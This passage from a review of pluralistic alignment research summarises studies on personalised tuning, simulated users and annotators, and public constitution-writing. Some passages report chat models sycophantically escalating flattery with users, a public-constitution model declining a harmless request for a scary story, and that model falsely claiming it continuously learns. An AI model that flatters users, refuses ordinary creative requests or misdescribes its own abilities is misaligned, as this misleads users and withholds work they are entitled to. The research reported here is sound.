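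Zhang and colleagues tuned models toward each of the four sets of values on PRISM's prompts, using GPT-4o to choose the reply that better fitted the target values. Models tuned on PRISM's original replies beat the model they started from only about as often as chance, while those tuned on the deliberately varied replies won roughly 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o labelled both sets of replies, so the difference came from the replies. But GPT-4o also judged the results, so the figures don't show that people holding those values would like the tuned models.

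### Tuning models for people who came back

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM's participants back about two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each person compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no further tuning.
- The pooled model was the same model after ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings.
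- The individual model used P-DPO, which adds a learned embedding for each user.
- The prompted model received a written description of the user, based either on demographics alone or on a GPT-4o summary of their PRISM data as well.

Participants completed four rounds, each on a different kind of topic. Three came from the original study, and the fourth, emotional wellbeing, was new. In each round, the participant wrote one opening message, saw all four replies and picked a favourite. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100 and stating the most they would pay for each per week. (The payments were hypothetical.)

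| Model | Favourite first reply | Rating compared with base | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the base model, including on the new topic. The individual model's lead over the other tuned model was small. Its 1.46-point lead in ratings was statistically significant, but its lead in the final rankings was not. Most of the benefit came from tuning on varied human feedback, and information about who gave the feedback added only a little.

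One explanation is that people want much the same things from a chat model, so most of them lose little when their preferences are pooled. Another, from Kirk and colleagues, is that the pooled model may personalise its answers indirectly. People with different preferences tend to ask about different things, so a model can learn which style suits which kind of question. If so, the pooled model might do worse when people with opposed preferences send the same prompt, as in the A and B example. PRISM has no data on that situation.

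Length explains part of the tuned models' success. Their first replies averaged about 355 characters, against 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the individual model kept a significant lead over the base model, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. The prompted model's deficit in the choices and rankings was no longer significant. Its poor results are also weak evidence against describing users in the prompt in general, because the team used small open models and didn't optimise the prompts.

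### Right about the average, wrong about the person

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographics, description of their values and instructions for AI models. In the easier version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the real person's four conversations. In the harder version, it held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them.

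To compare overall results, the researchers fitted a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. Each chat model $i$ gets a positive worth $w_i$, and the probability of a ranking is

$$P(1\succ 2\succ 3\succ 4)=\frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4}\cdot\frac{w_2}{w_2+w_3+w_4}\cdot\frac{w_3}{w_3+w_4}$$

Each fraction is the chance that the next model in the ranking beats all the models still left. The worths fitted to simulated rankings had a correlation with those fitted to human rankings of 0.99 for the easier version and 0.98 for the harder one, but each correlation rests on only four models. The easier version also put the pooled model ahead of the individual one, while people ranked them the other way round, so a researcher using it to choose between the two kinds of tuning would have picked the wrong one.

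Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well GPT-4o predicted each person's ranking of four models. The models form six pairs, and for each person and round, $\tau$ is the number of pairs that the predicted and actual rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, with the difference divided by six. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1 and random rankings average 0.

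| | Real people | GPT-4o ranks the real conversations | GPT-4o holds its own conversations | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's $\tau$ with the person's ranking | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Same favourite as the person | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% | 25% |
| First-placed model ranked best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% | 25% |
| Last-placed model ranked best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% | 25% |

A $\tau$ of 0.22 means agreeing with the person on about 61% of pairs, and 0.11 means about 56%. The human figure of 0.57, or about 79% of pairs, measures how consistent the order implied by people's ratings was with the ranking they gave in the same round. GPT-4o fell far short of this figure, though it may overstate how accurate a simulator could be, because people who repeated the task a month later would probably agree with themselves less.

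A simulation can get the overall result right while being wrong about many people. Suppose that 60% of people prefer one model to another. A simulator that used no information about them and picked that model at random 60% of the time would match the overall split, but it would agree with individuals only 52% of the time on average.

The last two rows of the table show position bias. GPT-4o favoured whichever model came first in its input, and in the harder version it ranked the first-placed model best more than six times as often as the last-placed one. People leaned only slightly toward the last position. The researchers shuffled the order every round, so the bias helped each model about equally over time. This protected the overall ranking but not the individual predictions. If the order were fixed, the overall ranking would be wrong too.

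Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and describe their way of prompting it as common but relatively naive. Their results reflect the kind of simulation many published studies have relied on, rather than the best that simulators can now do.

### Simulated users talk differently

When GPT-4o started conversations as a simulated user, it tended to raise familiar policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real participants brought up abortion, immigration to the UK, Israel and Palestine, or news from after GPT-4o's training. Researchers studying how people judge answers on the most divisive subjects could therefore find that simulated users seldom raise them.

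The team also compared users' messages by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring the distances between users. Simulated users were far more alike than real ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, was above 0.90 for every kind of topic. The gap was widest on emotional wellbeing, where real people differed most from one another.

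Another AI model scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits:

| Trait | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering or agreeing too readily with the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Repeating details from their own profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Writing naturally | 7.28 | 2.27 |

This changed how the chat models responded to flattery. With real people, flattery escalated. When a user became more flattering, the model's next message tended to be more flattering too, and vice versa. When a simulated user became more flattering, the model's next message tended to be less so. These are correlations within conversations, but they suggest that a test with simulated users could miss escalating flattery that occurs with real ones.

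### Personas that make people too alike

A simulation flattens people when it makes them seem more alike than they are. The PRISM-X distances are strong evidence that this happens, but they compare all users with one another, not just those in the same identity group. A simulation could in principle make everyone more similar while keeping the differences within each group in proportion.

Zhang and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), among others, on how uniform models' outputs become in uses such as simulating the viewpoints of demographic groups. Cheng and colleagues (2023) had warned that demographic prompts can produce caricatures. Losing the differences within a group is a particular problem for methods that try to preserve disagreement. If 60% of a community prefers blunt replies but the simulator makes every member prefer them, a majority vote still gives the right result,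 but a calibrated set of reward models would learn that the preference is unanimous.

Models can also give judgements that nobody in the sample shares. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) counted how often four small models gave a social media post a label that none of its human annotators had chosen. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were more confident in these labels than the two smaller ones. Discarding a model's low-confidence labels may therefore leave many of these errors in place. The models did not play personas, so the errors came from their default judgement.

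### Simulators that learn from people's own answers

Some newer simulators use a person's past decisions instead of a description of that person. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and either choose one or call them equal. Afterwards, the annotators watched a replay of their own work and explained each decision aloud. To predict an annotator's judgement of a new pair, the researchers showed a language model up to eight of that annotator's earlier judgements. The model first predicted whether the annotator would have a preference and, if so, then predicted which reply they would prefer.

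The recommended version used eight judgements with spoken explanations. It correctly predicted 58.1% of harmlessness judgements, compared with 48.2% for the same model without information about the annotator. For helpfulness, the figures were 55.8% and 50.0%. Across all versions, examples from the annotator being predicted worked better than examples from someone else, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the method learned something about individuals. Recording clicks and reading times was cheaper than collecting explanations but often made the predictions worse.

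However, across its versions, PersonaJudge did not significantly beat a much simpler method, which always guesses each person's most frequent answer. Some annotators call most pairs equal, so a program can predict their answers fairly well by always guessing "equal" without reading either reply.

The method also predicted annotators less accurately the more often they disagreed with the majority, with correlations of −0.46 for harmlessness and −0.68 for helpfulness, so it was least accurate for the people whom group averages represent worst. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, it predicted their exact choice about 36% of the time. A method based on majority opinion would get all of these cases wrong, as He and colleagues point out, but random guessing among three options would get 33% right.

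Surveys also provide evidence about real people. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a persona from the record of one person's behaviour. They used 30 such personas to predict how a demographic group would answer new questions, and averaged the predictions. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one.

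Personas based on film reviews, shopping histories or a different survey rarely did better than a prompt that gave only one fact, such as "You are Male". On the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll, the one-fact prompt had an error of 0.151, compared with 0.169 for the film-review personas. One reason is that Claude often guessed people's demographics wrongly and so assigned personas to the wrong groups. Supplying the true demographics generally reduced the error.

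Personas did help when they were written from answers to the same survey. In three trials that used 80% of the questions to write the personas and held back the rest for testing, the error fell from 0.131 to 0.111, from 0.147 to 0.139 and from 0.169 to 0.153. The gains were especially large for small groups, which need the help most. But the method first needs survey answers from members of those groups, so it can extend a survey but not replace one. The tests cover only Americans and measure opinions on survey questions, not preferences between chat replies.

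### Mixing real and simulated labels

A developer with some real labels could fill the gaps with simulated ones. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tested several ways of doing this. Their model, DEM-MoE, predicts how a particular person would rate a text. It contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that picks two or three of them based on the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics. The model can therefore use the same expert for people from similar backgrounds without treating them as identical.

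They first checked the simulated labels in isolation. Four language models simulated annotators with given demographics and rated texts in five datasets. On offensiveness, toxicity and the safety of chatbot conversations, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, did better than a program that always guessed the dataset's average rating. None of the four models beat that program on politeness or on doctors' communication with patients.

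The researchers then compared three ways of combining the labels. The first trained DEM-MoE on simulated labels and then on real ones. The second mixed them and treated them equally. The third gave each simulated label $x$ from a persona in demographic cluster $c$ the weight

$$w_x=A(x)\cdot\frac{1}{T(c)}\cdot\frac{1}{P_c}$$

while every real label had a weight of 1. $A(x)$ is higher when the simulator has matched real ratings from the persona's demographic groups more closely. $T(c)$ is the simulator's average error for the cluster, and $P_c$ is the cluster's share of the data. The formula therefore favours accurate labels and rare perspectives, but these aims can conflict. Suppose the simulator's average error is 1.0 for a cluster that makes up 5% of the data and 0.8 for one that makes up 50%. If $A$ is one divided by the same error, each label for the small cluster gets 6.4 times the weight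 of a label for the large one, even though it is less accurate.

No method worked best everywhere. Adding simulated labels helped most on offensiveness and chatbot safety, where human annotators often disagreed. Randomly drawn personas helped more than ones chosen to provide a range of views. Simulated labels helped little on politeness and not at all on doctor–patient communication, where ratings depend heavily on personal experience of healthcare. Xu and colleagues recommend using simulated labels sparingly for such tasks and never as a substitute for human judgement.

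In these experiments, the researchers predicted ratings of existing texts but did not tune a chat model on the results. The results still suggest that a developer should test simulated labels separately on each kind of prompt, because success at spotting offensive comments doesn't carry over to judging a doctor's manner.

### Giving a simulated community more weight

Nobody in these studies tuned a chat model with different weights on simulated communities, so the effect of doing so is a matter of inference. The arithmetic is simple, though. If $p_g$ is the true share of group $g$ that prefers an answer and $\hat p_g$ is the simulated share, the error in the weighted total is

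$$\sum_g w_g\,(\hat p_g-p_g)$$

Raising a simulated community's weight therefore also gives more weight to the simulator's errors about it.

Suppose a developer has real judgements from community A but only simulated ones for community B. 45% of A and 60% of B actually prefer the blunt reply, but the simulator's estimate for B is 20%.

| B's weight | True support for the blunt reply | Support with B simulated |
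|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 32.5% |

If B's weight is 10%, the warm reply wins with or without the error. At equal weights, the blunt reply should win, but the simulated data makes the warm one win by a wide margin. The developer meant to give B more influence but instead moved the result further from what B wants. In other cases, errors about two groups may partly cancel out, but a developer can't rely on that.

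Checking a simulation against the whole population may not reveal that it gets the groups within it wrong. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) describe a hypothetical population of two equal groups, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still predicts the overall rate of 50% correctly. If a developer then raised the first group's weight to 75%, true weighted support would be 65%, but the model would predict 35%.

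The remedy is to check the simulator within each group before increasing that group's weight. With 100 independent judgements from a random sample of B, the estimate of B's support for the blunt reply would usually be within 10 points of the truth, which is easily enough to expose a 40-point error.

### Real people are inconsistent too

Human feedback is a better guide to a community's preferences than a simulation, but it's imperfect. In about 31% of comparisons in PRISM-X, the model that people rated highest was not the one they ranked first. Their behaviour matched their stated preferences even less. The model they wrote to first, or most, matched their stated preference only about 30–39% of the time.

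People also rewarded flattery. Kirk and colleagues had an AI model score the chat models' replies for several traits and compared the scores with participants' ratings, adjusting for length and the other traits. Specific, concrete replies gained the most, at 4.9 rating points for each point of specificity on a ten-point scale. Each point of flattery and excessive agreement gained 2.3, and each point of acting like a friend gained 1.1. The tuned models had learned what people reward in a short conversation, and they scored higher than the others on all three traits. Kirk and colleagues warn that flattery and emotional attachment may harm users over months or years, though the experiment didn't follow anyone for that long.

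A more realistic simulator wouldn't solve this, because GPT-4o already rewarded length and flattery about as much as real participants did. These were among the human tendencies it reproduced best.

Participants' stated preferences were more stable than their choices. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the instructions for AI models that the participants had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. It is easy to agree with one's own words, and nearly half edited the text, but most changes were small. Over the same two years, the share of participants who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%.

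## Public input through written principles and deliberation

People's written instructions were stable in PRISM-X, which is one argument for asking the public for principles instead of labels. In this approach, members of the public write the constitution, and a model applies it through ordinary Constitutional AI.

Writing principles also takes less data than collecting labels. A community with few annotators can still write a page of rules, and Anthropic suggested in a memo on its first experiment that the method could tailor models to particular communities. The drawback is that the community then relies on a model to interpret each rule for each answer.

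### How 1,002 people wrote a constitution

Anthropic ran that experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tests ways for the public to shape AI. Huang, Liao and colleagues describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region but not by race. Candidates had to say they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot studies without this filter attracted spam. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter left out a large part of the public.

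Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, seven based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The organisers removed duplicates and anything nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because no constitution could give the chat model a way to report anything. That was a reasonable technical judgement at the time, but would be harder to defend for a model that can send emails.

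Polis then placed participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together. A clustering algorithm divided them into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

### What the consensus score lets through

To choose among the 275 statements, the team ranked them by group-aware consensus:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Here $s$ is a statement, $G$ is the set of opinion groups, and $P$ is the estimated chance that a random member of group $g$ agrees with the statement. Because the formula multiplies the groups' support, low support in either group lowers the score. The team worked down the ranking until it had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off score at 0.723.

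The table applies that cut-off to four invented statements, assuming that group A has 65% of the participants and group B has 35%.

| Invented statement | Support in A | Support in B | Overall support | GAC | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly popular | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| Popular in A, divisive in B | 98% | 60% | 85% | 0.59 | No |
| A priority for B that divides A | 50% | 98% | 67% | 0.49 | No |
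| Opposed by a small minority within each group | 95% | 90% | 93% | 0.86 | Yes |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. It is stricter than majority rule in one way, because group B can block the second statement despite its 85% support, whatever B's size. But B can't get its own priority into the constitution, even with two thirds of all participants in favour. Opponents of the last statement can't even block it, because they are too few or too scattered to form an opinion group. A consensus filter therefore protects a minority from rules it dislikes if the algorithm finds that minority, but it doesn't help the minority obtain a rule it needs.

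Some of the rejected statements show the same effect. The team left out one that said the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another that said it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the opinion groups did not agree on either. The constitution therefore gives no guidance on questions that divide the public, and the model relies on whatever it learned elsewhere. The final text also omits the organisers' starting statement about prioritising the needs of marginalised communities.

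Huang and colleagues were encouraged by how little participants disagreed. They measured polarisation as one minus the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing, so 0 means unanimity and 1 an even split. The median was 0.25, the score a statement would get if 80% agreed and 5% disagreed. Many of the statements were very general, though, and few people would vote against an AI being respectful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

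The cut-off has no independent justification either, because it depends on how many ideas Anthropic's constitution contains. If that constitution had contained 60 ideas, the same procedure would have dropped more than a third of the public's ideas. Huang and colleagues say there was no "true" reference point and that they wanted a text comparable to Anthropic's.

### From statements to instructions

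The team merged similar statements by hand and rewrote each one as an instruction for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", which turns a standard that an answer can meet into a quantity to maximise.

One of the 75 resulting principles was to choose the response that is "least scary". When asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on these principles declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The participants who supported the "least scary" principle may not have been thinking of horror stories.

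Wording also affects how much influence an idea has. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight, and they did not weight principles by their votes. Yet at least ten of the 75 principles concern truth or accuracy, and only one concerns people with disabilities. If training draws on all the principles equally often, truthfulness gets about ten times as many comparisons as disability, though nobody voted for that ratio.

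Participants also didn't vote on what to do when principles conflict. The public constitution includes a principle of truthfulness, but it also favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered that it was continuously learning and getting smarter. The standard model's answer, that it couldn't learn from new experiences, was closer to the truth. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and say that resolving them will need much more human input.

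### What changed in the model

The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the starting model, the human feedback on helpfulness and the random seed. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

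| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, based on 500 human comparisons for each pair of models. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent, although they call the gap in harmlessness just statistically significant. (Their text treats the score as harmlessness, but their table labels it "harmfulness", so its direction is not entirely clear.)

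The public model gave fewer stereotyped answers in all nine categories of a bias test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. This is the most favourable result for public input, but it comes from a single training run per constitution. It is also evidence about the constitution's text rather than its democratic origin, since Anthropic's staff could have written the same sentence about disability.

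On the opinion surveys that Santurkar and colleagues used, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group than the standard model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often gave no opinion, in line with the principles on impartiality. People can want a model that doesn't share their opinions, so a poor match on surveys doesn't by itself show that the model fails to follow the public's wishes.

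The experiment did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution. In February 2025, *C3AI*, a study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that no one had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle.

### OpenAI asks about cases

OpenAI started from particular answers and worked back to the text of its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compares the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

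Participants did not read the Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained the ranking. Separately, a reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and OpenAI compared the two sets of rankings.

People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, where a general principle such as "be respectful" gives little guidance.

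The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the text. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training, and a different model might read the Spec differently.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed amendments. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' written explanations. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

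OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others and set some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. Some of the adopted proposals clarified wording that already matched what participants wanted. OpenAI was less willing to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, especially those that apply across its platform. Reviewers also weighed risks that the rankings could not reveal, such as the risk that more permissive rules would allow large-scale political persuasion aimed at individuals. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

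OpenAI still presents this work as part of how it governs its models. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism that helps to "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. That is a strong description, given that OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to act on.

### Keeping the reasons, then pruning them

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published more of what the participants had said. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own.

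The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that contradict one another. A shorter "core" version keeps up to four per prompt, chosen for high ratings and mutual compatibility. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants wanted the answer to state a clear moral objection, but also to keep a neutral tone that did not scold the manager. The core version includes neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

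The full version can favour the organisers' ideas in a less visible way. A criterion's weight in the final score is

$$\bar r\times n^{1/4}$$

where $\bar r$ is its average rating and $n$ is the number of people who rated it. Nobody else saw the criteria that participants wrote themselves, so for those $n$ is 1. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average of 9, it contributes 18 points. If a participant writes one and rates it 9, it contributes 9. The rule sensibly discounts an idea that only one person has endorsed, but no one else had a chance to endorse it.

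To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The full version of the criteria ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking, and the core version 76%. Cutting an average of 15 criteria to about four therefore did not reduce agreement with the crowd, though a crowd average can hide the loss of a criterion that mattered only to a few people.

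### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue against making consensus the goal, because choosing the values most people already share means choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They instead propose a moral graph, developed at the Meaning Alignment Institute, which records which values people consider wiser than others in a given context.

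Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in choosing that matter for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value. One value is wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the wiser value clarifies what was important about the other or balances it with something else.

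The trial involved 500 people, recruited to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asking what to do. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in replying. If someone began with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a "values card" listing those points, which the participant could edit. Two people who both say they value honesty can end up with different cards, one about the strength of the evidence for a claim and the other about how a listener might misunderstand it.

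GPT-4 next wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

To find the leading values in each context, the researchers used PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. In its standard form, the score of value $v$ is

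$$R(v)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{u\to v}\frac{R(u)}{L(u)}$$

where $N$ is the number of values, the sum covers every value $u$ with an arrow to $v$, $L(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$, and $d$ is usually 0.85. Suppose that three values have arrows to value P, P has a single arrow to Q, and two other values have arrows to R. If a value with no incoming arrows scores 1, then P scores 3.55, R scores 2.70 and Q about 4.02. Q comes first with only one arrow, because that arrow comes from a value that itself beat three others.

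Ranking values with PageRank could let relevant experience count without anyone choosing experts in advance. In the 60 conversations where participants said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when they counted direct votes. The finding is promising, but it rests on one value that came up in about 13 (22%) of those conversations.

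With PageRank, a single arrow can also change the result. In the example, P would win without the arrow from P to Q, and whether that arrow exists depends on how a majority judges a story written by GPT-4. The researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. One direct check would be to have GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story about the opposite change.

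About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair position relative to its neighbours in the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis exercises with similar samples, one repeating the Anthropic study, and the moral graph scored higher on every relevant question about legitimacy. Part of the advantage may come from the 15 minutes participants spent with an attentive interviewer. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so participants were judging a diagram of values rather than a chatbot's behaviour.

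The graph does offer more detail, since a public principle such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" gives a model almost no guidance. But Klingefjord and colleagues overstate their case by listing "The AI should not give advice" among the shared values that the Anthropic process found. Huang and colleagues report that they rejected that statement for lack of support.

The moral graph also doesn't resolve every conflict. About 4% of the time, participants found no value that balanced two others, so the researchers left the conflict out and allowed the model discretion. They suggest separate models or a vote for questions that are really about who wins and who loses.

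### Who sets the agenda, and who deliberates

In each exercise, the organisers decided what the public could discuss. Anthropic's participants could propose rules for a chatbot's behaviour, but not for how the company made decisions. Huang and colleagues worry that their method could distract from public input into those decisions. OpenAI's participants judged prompts that the company had selected, and the participants in the moral graph study had three questions to choose from.

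Huang and colleagues doubt that their starting statements made much difference, because only the first voters were especially likely to see them. How they moderated and merged statements, and where they set the cut-off, probably mattered more. They published the anonymised votes and the code, so outsiders can repeat the selection with a different cut-off. This makes the organisers' control easier to challenge, though participants still can't overrule them.

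Supporters of deliberation claim that people judge better after hearing other views and reasons. The moral graph study offers some support, since 70% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values and 75% said they had gained respect for them. These are self-reports, and the stories participants had read were written by GPT-4. Participants did not talk to one another in any of the three studies, so none tested whether discussion improves people's judgements. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion might have produced a more considered public view.

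OpenAI's experience shows why discussion might matter. Its participants judged answers one prompt at a time and did not weigh, for example, demand for erotica against children's safety or the risk of emotional dependence. The company's reviewers considered such wider risks afterwards, so its own staff did most of the deliberating. OpenAI could have shared the reviewers' concerns with the participants and asked them to rank the answers again.

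## Who should have a say, and how much

In OpenAI's exercise, members of the public ranked answers, and the company's staff decided which of the public's wishes to act on. Whether that was fair depends on what the participants were there to do. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely make participants' role clear, although it should determine whom they recruit and how they combine the responses.

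### Three roles for an annotator

Annotators may simply stand in for the designers on cases the designers have no time to decide. They try to answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they think is wrong.

Annotators may instead give evidence. If a pharmacist marks a dosage as wrong, the designers have a reason to believe it is wrong, whatever they thought before. Annotators can also give evidence about a community's views, such as whether most people in a country would find a word offensive.

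Finally, annotators may exercise authority, meaning that their answers give the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, even if the designers disagree. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have such authority. A random, representative group might, like a small legislature, but the developer would probably have to agree to let it decide.

| Role | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to combine the answers |
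|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which reply best fits company policy? | One verdict per pair, with disagreement treated as error |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Usually one verdict per pair |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Keep the share on each side |
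| Exercising authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to give this reply? | By a fair rule, with majority rule as a starting point |

Suppose 70 of 100 annotators find a joke about a religion acceptable. If the designers are using annotators only to extend their own judgement, they can read the joke and side with the other 30. If they want to know what the community thinks, they should just record the 70% figure. If the annotators have authority over the decision, the majority may prevail, unless the 30 have a claim to protection.

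Condorcet's jury theorem supports deciding questions of fact by majority vote. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such annotators, this rises to 92%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right just 35% of the time. The theorem does not apply to questions that have no right answer.

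Coyne sorts well-known projects by these roles. InstructGPT's annotators extended the designers' judgement, and OpenAI marked down candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's early crowdworkers, who interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, provided evidence. Jury learning gives its jurors something closer to authority, because the developer chooses them for who they are.

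Some reasons for giving people a say can be combined. People accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because the court chose the jurors at random. But a developer can't coherently give annotators authority while dismissing those who disagree with the designers, because the annotators' authority depends on their independence.

A developer that claims public authority while keeping control also misplaces responsibility, a risk Coyne calls "responsibility laundering". For example, a company might recruit a representative panel, drop the members who dissent most and settle hard cases in a staff chat room. If the model causes harm and the company points to the panel, some of the blame seems to fall on the annotators, although the designers kept the power to decide.

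By this test, OpenAI consulted the public but did not give it authority. That is legitimate as long as the company describes it as consultation.

Annotators answer to the company that pays them, so it is doubtful that they can have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments create agencies and then let them operate independently. The comparison is limited because an agency usually has a legal mandate that ministers can't ignore at will, while an annotation panel has only the developer's promise. Panels may also defer to the developer without being told to. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that annotators tend to put what they think the requester expects ahead of their own views, so even a diverse panel can reproduce the designers' opinions.

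Coyne doesn't think the public should decide everything. Developers have property rights in their models and a reputation to protect, so they may choose a cheerful or a neutral tone. Keeping decisions with the developer also makes it clear who is responsible. Deciding whether a model should take a stance on a disputed election requires public authority, while a dosage should be checked against evidence. Coyne therefore recommends separate annotation pipelines for separate kinds of judgement. This leaves open how much each pipeline should count when their results conflict, and Coyne suggests asking which of the three roles should settle that too.

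### Grounds for unequal weight

The natural default is to give each member of a panel with authority an equal say. In ordinary training, however, people who supply more comparisons have more influence. A developer can correct this by giving each person the same total weight, but must still choose whom to include. If only users are included, people who never use the model but are affected by it have no say.

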